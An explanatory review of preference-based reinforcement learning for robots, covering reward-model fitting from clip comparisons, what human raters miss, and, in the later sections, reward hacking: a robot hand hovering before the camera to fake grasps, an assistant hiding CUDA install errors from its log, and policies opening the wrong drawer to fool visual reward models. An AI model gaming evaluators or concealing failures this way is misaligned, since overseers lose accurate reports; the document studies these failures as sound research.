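# Human judgement of robot and simulated-agent behaviour as a training signal

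## How a comparison of two clips becomes a reward function

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or an agent in a simulator, on people's comparisons of its behaviour. A person (the rater) watches two short recordings, or clips, and picks the better one. The rater's recorded choice is called a label. A computer uses hundreds or thousands of labels to fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, and the robot then practises until its scores are high. Most readers will know the technique from chatbots, where raters compare pieces of text, but many of its fundamental methods come from control and robotics, as Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

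Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a hand-written reward function instead of human comparisons. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the function returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a clip or a whole episode. The learning algorithm changes the policy by trial and error to increase the return. This produces the intended behaviour only if the reward function describes the task, and writing such a function is often the difficult part for robots.

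### Recognising a task and writing it down

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Anyone watching would see the failure at once. To rule it out, the reward must also require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block, and a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

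Even experts make mistakes when they write reward functions by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only after it has drunk. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy did not match the task. They tended to grade each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up the grades over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns too much, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

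There are more ways to make such mistakes with a robot that has a dozen joints. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward that the company's researchers wrote by hand to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. It multiplies backward rotation by a weighted sum that includes height, backward sliding and a product of actions and velocities. The researchers spent two hours writing it. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than one they trained on less than an hour of a person's choices.

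Language models now write some reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model proposes reward code, trains policies on it and revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically outperform hand-written ones, but the process is still trial and error, and someone or something has to judge the behaviour after each round. For physical robots, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, still call reward design a "central bottleneck", especially in long manipulation tasks, where a signal of only success or failure gives the learner too little information.

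### The training loop

Most later work builds on the training loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Learning from comparisons already existed, but they made it work with neural networks on tasks far more complex than before.

1. The policy acts in the simulator, at first more or less at random, and the system records the result.
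2. The system cuts the recordings into clips of one to two seconds and picks pairs to show, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
3. A rater watches the two clips and gives one of four answers: left is better, right is better, they are equal, or "can't tell".
4. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until it predicts the stored answers as well as it can.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the return, now computed from the reward model's scores.
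6. The changed policy produces behaviour that no rater has judged yet, and new clips go back to the rater.

These processes run at the same time, so the policy does not wait for the rater. Step 5 saves the rater's time because the reward model scores all of the policy's experience. The policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of it, far more than any person could watch. The rater sees only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, according to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017).

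Christiano and colleagues also tried skipping step 6 by collecting all the labels before training the policy. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that once feedback stops, the policy reaches situations that no label covers, where the reward model sometimes overestimates the reward. Training then steers the policy towards those situations. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a quarter of their labels from the untrained policy and the rest during training, at a rate that fell to half its starting value after two million time steps.

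### From choices to numbers

A rater never supplies a reward. "Left is better" contains no quantity, and it concerns a whole clip, while the learning algorithm needs a number at every time step. A statistical model of choice bridges the gap. Write R(A) for the return of clip A under the reward model, that is, the sum of its scores over the time steps of the clip. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, gives the probability that a rater chooses A over B:

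P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability that a person prefers one clip to the other depends only on the difference between the two returns, and it follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and a large difference gives one close to 0 or 1. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

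Suppose the reward model gives clip A a return of 3 and clip B a return of 1. The predicted probability that the rater picks A is then exp 3 / (exp 3 + exp 1), which is about 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. Returns of 103 and 101 would give the same probability. Because both clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every time step doesn't change the predictions. Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the learned reward to a standard range before the policy trains on it.

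Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the recorded answers least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored pairs:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) · ln P(A over B) + μ(B) · ln P(B over A) ]

Here μ records the answer. If the rater picked A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; if the rater called the clips equal, both are one half. The sum excludes pairs the rater marked "can't tell". In the example, picking A adds 0.13 to the loss, picking B adds 2.13, and a tie adds 1.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the returns is proportional to the prediction error. Its magnitude is 0.88 if the rater picks B and 0.12 if the rater picks A. The unexpected label therefore moves the reward model about seven times as much as the expected one, which helps if the label is right. Partly to reduce the effect of mistaken answers, Christiano and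 colleagues assumed that a tenth of all answers are random.

The formula also relates the difference in return between two clips to how often raters prefer one over the other. If raters choose A over B in 88 of 100 showings, the best-fitting difference is 2; if they choose it in 60 of 100, the difference is 0.41. Comparisons across many clips allow the reward model to divide the return among individual time steps. A clip in which the robot falls loses to many others, and the model fits those choices most easily by giving low scores to the moments of falling. This method assumes that raters choose according to the reward summed over each clip. Most work still makes that assumption, as *SP3O* (2026) notes, although critics have argued that raters also consider where a clip ends.

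### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on seven Atari games. Each comes with a reward written by its designers, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. To avoid leaking information about this reward, they also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the agent could have learned from an early ending that falling is bad.

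The raters were mostly contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They averaged three to five seconds per answer, so an experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time. Their instructions told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it, but also gave specific rules for individual tasks. For the one-legged Hopper, raters were to compare the movement of its centre to the right, and use height to break ties. For Reacher, an arm that should touch a target, being near the target for a while and then far from it counted as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. On these tasks the contractors were applying a criterion the researchers had written, so the results are evidence of how well people can do that, and much weaker evidence of whether their own preferences make a good objective.

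For comparison, the researchers replaced the person with a synthetic rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher hidden reward. With 700 labels, the robot policies came close to those trained directly on the hidden reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than those policies, possibly because the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes learning easier. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Christiano and colleagues add that differences in the scale of the reward or in the training settings may also contribute.

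The 700 human labels used for each robot task were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. On the Atari games, 5,500 human labels per game gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about level with 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling, which concentrated many labels on a narrow range of situations. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained in the ordinary way on the game's score.

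The backflip was part of a separate set of trials on behaviours that had no existing reward. It took 900 labels and less than an hour. A two-legged robot, the Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 labels, and the Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300.

These results are striking for so little human time, but the evidence about human feedback is limited. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average three or five. The researchers also observed that training on a learned reward is less stable than training on a given one, so a difference on one task may be due to chance. They supplied the labels for Reacher, Cheetah and all the new behaviours themselves, so the backflip shows what an expert with a clear picture of the goal can teach. The experiment established that a person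 can replace the reward function on such tasks, but it measured only roughly how much performance is lost when the person makes mistakes.

### Random error, systematic error and the benchmark reward

Those mistakes come in two kinds with different consequences. Random error does not depend on what the clips show. If a rater hits the wrong key on one answer in ten, whatever is on the screen, about 900 of 1,000 labels for a pair in which A is plainly better will still favour A. The fitted difference between the clips will be too small, but their order will be right, and further labels will make that order more certain.

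Systematic error depends on the content of the clips, so it recurs. If the camera angle makes a robot that leans forward look like one that moves forward, most raters will prefer the leaning robot every time, and collecting more labels will reinforce the wrong ranking. Similarly, in the 2017 work, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp it. Even a small bias can distort the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which deals with language models but uses the same choice formula, gives the example of a bias that raises the probability of choosing one of two equally good answers from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is equivalent to a difference of 0.12 in return, which the reward model cannot distinguish from a real preference.

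Counting errors of either kind requires a right answer. Researchers usually take it from the benchmark reward, the hand-written reward that comes with a simulated task. By this standard, a synthetic rater is never wrong, and a person is wrong whenever they disagree with the benchmark reward. This is convenient, but it assumes that the hand-written reward is correct, and experts find such rewards hard to write.

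On Ant the disagreement helped. The instructions asked raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and their judgement was a better guide for learning than the benchmark reward's bonus for staying upright. In Enduro the raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, which the game's score does not count. More recently, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a study in which two of its authors rated simulated humanoids on walking and crawling tasks. Nine of 67 trained policies earned over 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies that scored about as well, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. With two raters this is a small study, but few people would call either behaviour walking or crawling, so a rater who marked such a clip down would be wrong only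 when judged against the benchmark reward.

Sometimes, though, the benchmark reward includes something important that a rater cannot see. The standard versions of the robot tasks subtract reward for large torques, the turning forces in the joints. Torque is not visible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty before comparing people with the synthetic rater. If they had kept it, raters would have chosen the lower-scoring clip in every pair where the penalty decided the ranking. On a real robot, the benchmark's ranking of those pairs would have been the better one, because high torque can wear out a motor.

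## What raters see and miss when they watch a robot move

Raters cannot take torque into account, because cameras don't record it. They also overlook or misjudge some things that are visible on screen. The evidence on robots comes mainly from interviews and small trials. Finer measurements exist for animated human figures, but applying them to robots takes some guesswork.

### What viewers look for in a robot arm

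Before designing their labelling system, *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people aged 19 to 28, who on average rated their familiarity with robotics at 1.9 out of 5. Each participant compared 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm picks up one of six cans from a table and puts it into a bin. They then watched a recording of their screen, explained what they had been thinking, and answered questions about their criteria. Labelling took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair, compared with three to five seconds in the 2017 experiments, which used much shorter clips.

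Lyu and colleagues grouped the features that participants mentioned under three criteria:

| Criterion | Features | Missing from the video |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, distances between objects, contact force | Contact force |
| Efficiency | Speed, path length, time, power use | Power use |
| Task quality | Smoothness of speed and path, orientation of the gripper to the can, position of the grasp | |

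Every participant put either safety or efficiency first. Fewer recognised task quality as a criterion, but when participants talked through their recordings, half mentioned smoothness and five mentioned the orientation of the can. Raters' stated priorities therefore don't cover everything they look at.

Raters and engineers also care about different things. Four participants said they would ignore some specialised measures from the robotics literature, which they found hard to interpret or unimportant. One disregarded the tilt of the arm and cared more about whether the object was safe and the robot finished in an acceptable time. If the tilt matters to whoever runs the robot, the robot will not learn to control it from this participant's labels.

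One participant also missed something the video did show, a minor collision between the can and the table. This is a single example from 432 comparisons, but interviews are a poor way to find more because people cannot report what they did not see. The videos ran at 20 frames per second, so a light tap can begin and end in the 50 milliseconds between two frames.

The participants' criteria changed as they watched. Eight of the twelve knew too little about the robot's abilities to settle on criteria that would cover every new situation. One first treated knocking over a can as a serious fault because he expected that the robot couldn't pick it up afterwards. He changed the priority he gave to collisions after he saw the robot push a can over and still grasp it. Many also found it hard to judge path length because they did not know how long or short the arm's path could be. A detour that looks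 wasteful at first may turn out to be ordinary once a rater has compared more pairs.

This matters for training because the fitting procedure treats early and late labels as answers to the same question. For the knocked-over can, it would set a penalty between the rater's two standards. A rater who stopped after a few pairs would have applied only the first standard, which rested on a wrong guess about what the robot could do.

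### Forces, power and hidden instructions

The participants said they would consider contact force and power use if given the figures. One added that judging power use would require knowing which joints consume the most. A simulator can supply these figures. For each video, Lyu and colleagues computed the largest force exerted by the end of the arm and used the sum of the joint rotations as a rough stand-in for power.

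Raters often can't see how hard a robot is gripping something, even if they watch closely. Videos of a gripper holding a metal can lightly and squeezing it hard will look the same until the can slips or dents. A rater comparing them can only call a tie or choose for some other reason, so the reward model learns to give both grips about the same score, however many labels it is trained on.

Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalty from their robot tasks because raters cannot see torque. Their reward model, however, did receive information about the robot's effort, because its inputs included the robot's actions as well as its observations. It could learn to penalise large torques indirectly if they tended to produce jerky movement that raters disliked. This would not work for a robot that strains against an immovable object, because the effort is large but the video hardly changes.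 In that case, the designer has to add a penalty by hand or show the rater a torque measurement next to the video.

Sometimes the rater also needs to know what the robot was told to do. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on reward functions written by a language model. In each round the model wrote six functions, the researchers trained a policy on each, and a volunteer picked the best and the worst of the six resulting videos. Yu and colleagues left one standard task, making a robot dog follow random commands, out of the human trials because people could not easily tell from the videos alone whether the dog was obeying. They suggest that future work combine people's preferences with measurements that cover part of the task.

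### Camera position and apparent speed

All twelve participants in the *FARPLS* interviews preferred to watch the arm from the front for the task as a whole, but this view was not the best one for two of the features they associated with safety. Lyu and colleagues later selected still images to draw attention to particular features, taking each from the camera that showed it best. They used the front view only for the can's highest point. They showed collisions from a different camera, and the can's closest approach to the table's edge from above.

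Speed is especially hard to judge from one camera. In trials by Yu and colleagues, volunteers compared how fast simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" ran. The figures ran in different directions, which made errors likely. If a figure runs at an angle θ to the camera's line of sight, only the fraction sin θ of its speed appears as movement across the screen. At 30 degrees that fraction is one half, so a robot running at four metres per second crosses the screen at the same speed as one running straight across it at two metres per second, if both are equally far away. The rest of its movement appears as a change in size, which is a weaker cue.

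This error is close to random if every policy runs in all directions equally often, but if one policy always runs towards the camera, raters will systematically underrate it.

Misjudged speed may have lowered the scores in the trials, but the results don't isolate its effect. Yu and colleagues compared volunteers with a program that always picked the best and worst videos by the true task score, and with a version that received no feedback. On the humanoid task, the final scores were 8.39 with volunteers, 9.23 with the program and 8.31 without feedback. On the ant task, they were 11.14, 12.04 and 9.35. Volunteer feedback therefore raised the ant's score considerably but the humanoid's hardly at all. However, scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.63 for the humanoid without feedback, and the volunteers may have made other mistakes.

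A camera that moves with the robot creates another problem. It keeps the robot in the middle of the picture, so viewers have to judge its speed from the ground passing underneath and the rhythm of its legs. In *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models*, Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1998) report that their simulated human runner looked more natural when the camera moved at a constant speed. The same running looked jerky when the camera matched every acceleration of the runner's centre of mass. They add that a textured ground and shadows help viewers see how the feet move. These observations are informal, but they suggest that when raters compare smoothness, the choice of camera could change their answers without any change in the robot's movement.

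### How small a difference people can see

Researchers in computer animation have studied how large a difference in motion must be before viewers notice it, because animators want to know which flaws they need to fix. Their test figures are mostly human, and people have a lifetime of practice at watching humans. Viewers readily recognise walking, running or dancing from only 10 to 12 points of light on the joints of an otherwise invisible person, and in some studies they could identify friends by their gait.

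This skill may not carry over to machines. Hodgins and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewers watched one dot swing like a pendulum around a fixed dot. The viewers perceived a flexible bar between the dots, although the dots moved as if joined by a rigid one. A rater watching an unfamiliar mechanism may likewise misread how its parts are connected.

Hodgins and colleagues tested whether the way a body is drawn affects how well people see its movement. Students watched pairs of four-second animations of a runner and said whether the two movements were the same or different. The runner was a stick figure in 20 pairs and a solid, human-shaped body made of polygons in another 20. Half the pairs in each set showed different movements, which the researchers made by changing how the runner's upper body moved. They tested three kinds of change, each with a new group of students.

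They scored each student with a measure of sensitivity that separates seeing a difference from a mere habit of answering "different":

log α = ½ · [ ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(F / (1 − F)) ]

H is the fraction of differing pairs that the student correctly called different, and F is the fraction of identical pairs that the student wrongly called different. A student who calls every pair different has a high H but an equally high F, and so scores no better than guessing, which gives 0. For a student who favours neither answer, a score of 1 corresponds to 73% correct.

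| Change to the running motion | Largest change | Students | Average gain in sensitivity with the solid body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the torso | 10 times the original | 26 | 0.43 |
| Swing of the arms | 1.5 times the original | 24 | 0.41 |
| Irregular wobble at the waist, shoulders and neck | About 9 degrees either way | 26 | 0.74 |

The students were more sensitive with the solid body in all three experiments, and the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. A student who got 73% right with the stick figure would get about 81% right with the solid body for torso rotation, and about 85% for the wobble. Several students were certain that they had done better with the stick figure when they had done worse, so a rater's confidence may be a poor measure of how much they have seen.

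Hodgins and colleagues caution that a solid body may not be better for every kind of movement. They warn more firmly that comparisons between different renderings may be meaningless, because viewers' sensitivity can differ so much. Familiarity also seems to matter, since the three researchers answered nearly every question correctly with either figure when they took the tests themselves.

Many simulated robots have bodies that look more like the stick figure than a person. If the result applies to them too, raters will miss some differences in movement that a more detailed drawing would reveal. The reward model will then give two movements that differ in these ways about the same score, as with the light and the hard grip, even if the difference matters to the robot's owner.

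### Errors of equal size that look unequal

Viewers also notice some kinds of error more easily than others. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors of controlled size to the airborne, or ballistic, phase of recorded human jumps and measured how well viewers detected them. Viewers detected errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. From these results, they proposed an error measure that gives more weight to errors viewers notice more easily.

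A robot in a sound physics simulator cannot gain speed in mid-air for no reason, so these errors should not arise there. But raters may still notice excessive acceleration more readily than excessive deceleration, and so systematically penalise it more. No one has measured this for robots in these studies.

In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) showed viewers the same ballistic jumping motions on different characters. Previous studies were hard to compare because they had used anything from detailed human models to plain spheres. The size and type of error affected viewers similarly whatever the character, but viewers were more sensitive to some types of error on the more human-like characters. Further tests suggested that seeing the character prepare for the jump may help viewers notice errors. The researchers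 found no evidence that this happens because viewers notice a mismatch between the preparation and the flight.

Short clips may leave out the preparation for a movement, which raters may use to judge it. The 2017 robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, so some would have begun with the robot already in the air. A study cited by Hodgins and colleagues found that viewers needed 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, or about two step cycles, to tell the sex of a walker shown as dots. Choosing the better of two robots is a different task, but the finding suggests that some qualities of a gait become visible only over several steps.

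Animators and roboticists also use perceptual thresholds differently. *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* investigates how far a character's feet can slide over the floor before viewers notice, because correcting smaller slips wastes processing time. This is sensible for a video game, but a walking robot whose feet slip by the same amount may be close to falling, even though the clip looks fine.

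### Judgements of generated human motion

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) collected the largest set of judgements in this area, MotionPercept, which covers computer-generated human movement. Each question showed four 2.5-second animations made from the same description or action label, and raters chose the most natural one or answered "all good" or "all bad". Ten raters answered 18,260 questions covering 73,040 animations, and they could not pick a single best animation in only 2.29% of the questions.

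To measure agreement, the researchers gave 312 of the questions to all ten raters separately. All ten gave the same answer on 82.37% of them, and pairs of raters agreed 90% of the time. This agreement is very high for a choice among six answers. But the other 55 questions were apparently hard. If 90% is the average over all pairs of raters, two raters agreed on those questions only about 43% of the time.

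The design of the study favoured agreement. Raters received a list of common faults, including jitter, sliding feet, distorted limbs and body parts that pass through each other, and had to reject animations that had them. They also had to pass a pilot test. An expert then checked a tenth of each batch, and raters had to redo the batch unless they matched the expert on more than 90% of the sample. The results show that trained people can apply a shared standard to visible faults in human movement, but not how often untrained raters would agree about a robot arm, where there is no such familiar standard and two competent performances may differ only in style.

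The researchers then used the labels to train a reward model, MotionCritic, with the same Bradley-Terry formula as in the robot work. It takes joint positions as input instead of video and returns one score for the whole movement. It matched human choices much better than earlier automatic measures did. For example, a check on contact between the feet and the ground doesn't detect an arm that twists in an impossible way, which raters spot at once. The researchers also used MotionCritic's scores to fine-tune an existing motion generator, and its output improved after a few training steps.

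The animations in MotionPercept show body positions but not the forces that would produce them. A rater can reject a movement that looks impossible, but cannot check whether a body of a certain weight and strength could perform it. A high score from MotionCritic is therefore evidence that a movement looks natural, but only weak evidence that a physical humanoid could perform it without falling.

The trials by Yu and colleagues come closer to robotics, because their humanoid has to obey simulated physics. In one task, they wanted it to jump like a real person but had no satisfactory formula for this. Usually the humanoid lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which looks odd but gets it off the ground, so it would score well on a reward based on height alone. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a video in which the humanoid tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground.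 By the fifth and sixth rounds, it was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before the jump. Seventeen of 20 other volunteers preferred the result to a jump produced without human feedback. Each of them compared only one pair of videos, so this is evidence about one successful policy. But the volunteer in the first round did recognise a promising movement before it had achieved anything that a simple measure of jumping would reward.

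## When the camera hides the outcome

A rater who misses a small detail, such as a light tap between a can and a table, spoils the label for one clip. The damage is greater when a whole type of behaviour looks better on screen than it is. Raters score what they can see, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so no intent to deceive is needed for the problem to spread.

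### The hand in front of the object

In the best-known case, from the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object instead of grasping it. To the person judging the clips, the hand seemed to be holding the object.

The trick works because a single image contains little information about depth. Every point along a line of sight appears at the same spot in the image, so a hand in front of a ball can cover the same part of the picture as a hand around it. Hovering is also much easier to learn than grasping, because the hand only has to reach a certain region of space, whereas a grasp requires the fingers to touch the object in the right places and close on it. A policy that starts with random movements will probably hover long before it grasps. Raters prefer those clips to clips in which the hand is nowhere near the object, so the policy learns to hover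 more often. When it does eventually grasp something, the grasp looks no better to raters than the hover, so their labels don't favour grasping.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters estimate depth. OpenAI says that this addressed the problem, but gives no figures for how often raters mistook a false grasp for a real one before or after the change. The fix also depended on someone noticing that the grasp was false, because a high score from the reward model would not have revealed it.

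### Training on apparent return

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. Its examples are software assistants, but the analysis covers any agent whose raters see only part of what happens.

Write s for the full sequence of states in a clip, including whatever the camera misses, and G(s) for its true return. The rater sees only the observations O(s), such as a video. From these the rater forms a belief b, which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that could lie behind the video. The rater scores the clip by its expected return under that belief, and chooses between clips according to the Bradley-Terry formula with these scores. The fitting procedure wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything. Given unlimited labels, it therefore recovers the apparent return, up to a constant that makes no difference:

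G_obs(s) = Σ b(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′

Two clips that look identical have the same apparent return, even if their true returns differ. Training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average apparent return, instead of J, its average true return.

The gap between the two has two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which apparent return exceeds true return, counting zero for clips where it does not. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same in the other direction. It follows that J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻. Now compare the policy that is truly best with the policy that training selects, and suppose that neither is best by the other's standard. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the gap must be larger for it. Either E⁺ has risen, or E⁻ has fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities:

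- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the truly best policy, and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the truly best policy, but a lower true return.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater and doesn't imply intent. Overjustification is less obviously a fault, since it leaves the rater better informed. It is a fault when informing the rater takes more time or effort than the information is worth, for example when a student spends a whole supervision meeting proving that they did last week's work.

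In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them, while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can also run the second installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no entry. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a complete installation 11, a logged failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. If the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, leaving error messages on is worth 3.5 on average and hiding them is worth 3. But a rater who finds no entry may think it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. That rater values a log with no entry at −2, the average of −5 and 1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 4.5 on average, so training on this rater's choices selects the method that hides errors.

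The example of overjustification concerns installing NumPy, a software package. The installation normally logs only errors, so a suspicious rater who sees no output may think the assistant skipped it. The assistant can prove otherwise with a long log, which the rater would prefer not to read. When Lang and colleagues simulated a rater who thought no output had only a 10% chance of meaning success, the assistant learned to produce the long log, although the quiet installation was better. When the rater put the chance at 90%, the assistant learned to skip the installation and still got credit for it. Making raters more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other. A robot arm might similarly learn to waste time by holding every object up to the camera.

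The theorem makes the strong assumptions that a single rater with fixed values calculates expected returns from beliefs about complete sequences of states, and that each state always produces the same observation. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. Still, the theorem doesn't show how large the loss is or how often it occurs, and it describes the best policy under the learned reward, which training may never reach. The experiments used tiny decision problems and simulated raters, with no people or robots.

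### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the theory applies to the grasping hand. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. Whenever the rater sees what looks like a grasp, they assign a probability of 0.9 to it being real.

| | Real grasps | Apparent grasps | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Policy B | 0% | 95% | 0 | 0.86 |

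Training prefers B, which never grasps anything. This is deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates B by 0.86 and does not overestimate A at all.

A more sceptical rater would still wrongly rank B above A. A rater who believed only 40% of apparent grasps would value A at 0.24 and B at 0.38, and any other level of belief above zero would also scale both figures equally. Lang and colleagues show that the gap disappears for a rater who knows exactly which policy produced the clip and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Such a rater would give B no credit, but would already know enough to judge it almost without the video.

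Adding raters who see the same camera view makes the wrong policy more likely to win. Suppose each rater sees one clip from each policy, chooses the one with an apparent grasp, and tosses a coin if both or neither show one. B wins outright in 38% of pairs and A in 3%, and the coin decides the remaining 59%, so raters choose B 67.5% of the time. The chance that a majority favours B is about 80% with ten labels and over 99.9% with 100. Agreement between raters does not reveal the error, because they all see the same misleading view.

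### When the choices still reveal the true return

Some of the damage comes from the fitting procedure's false assumption that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what the procedure could learn if it were given the rater's exact beliefs. The rater's choices would then determine the average value of the possible states behind each observation, but not necessarily the value of each state. In the grasping example, the choices would show that 0.9 times the value of a grasp plus 0.1 times the value of a hover equals 0.9. A grasp worth 1 and a hover worth 0 fit this equation, but so do a grasp worth 0 and a hover worth 9.

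The true return can be recovered, apart from a constant, exactly when no such alternative exists, that is, when ker M ∩ im Γ = {0}. M is the table of the rater's beliefs, and its kernel (ker M) contains every change to the returns that cancels out in the rater's averages. Γ adds up rewards for single states into returns, and its image (im Γ) contains every return that can arise this way.

The CUDA example fails the test. A successful installation leaves the same entry whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the choices cannot determine the value of each outcome separately. The NumPy example passes because returns are sums of rewards for single states, which leaves only one possible value for the ambiguous outcome.

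Lang and colleagues tried four settings of these two examples. Ordinary fitting led to a suboptimal policy in all four, while fitting with the rater's known beliefs led to the best policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those three to luck. They also prove that when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return. But no one has a table of a real rater's beliefs about every state of a robot, so the researchers suggest modelling beliefs about a few important features instead.

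### Look-alike success in learned visual rewards

Robot researchers increasingly replace the human rater with a visual reward model, which scores camera images against a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what policies learn from such scores. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer while the drawer above it was already partly open. They trained the same starting policy on different rewards and used the simulator's records to check which drawer the arm opened. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials and opened the upper one instead in 14.1%.

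| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a visual reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, read from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

In this case the camera did show which drawer moved, but the reward model didn't reliably distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. This affects training in the same way as a camera that hides the outcome. Robometer's published training method ends an episode when its estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On this task, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes.

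A researcher could easily miss the problem, because the success rate rose and Robometer looked accurate overall. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were fumbles that accomplished little and were easy to recognise. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original frequency of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with the outcome's score. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer only has to score higher than fumbling, even if opening the right drawer scores higher still. The same reasoning fits the 2017 hand, because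 hovering only had to look better than missing.

The researchers tested the explanation by making predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, with a decoy cube nearby. They used the starting policy's behaviour to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The drawer result also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time and the policies trained on Robometer 24.2%, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

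### Depth cues and second cameras

The evidence for the white lines used in 2017 is still anecdotal and comes from one task. The lines should help raters judge the distance between the hand and the object when both are visible, but they cannot help when the hand covers the point of contact.

A second camera at the side can reveal failures that the first one hides. In the constructed example, suppose raters credit a grasp only when it looks real from both cameras. If B passes this test in 5% of trials, its apparent return falls from 0.86 to about 0.05. B would have to pass in 60% of trials to match A. Training will still favour a failed grasp that looks real from both cameras, so the second camera has to be placed where such a grasp is hard for training to find.

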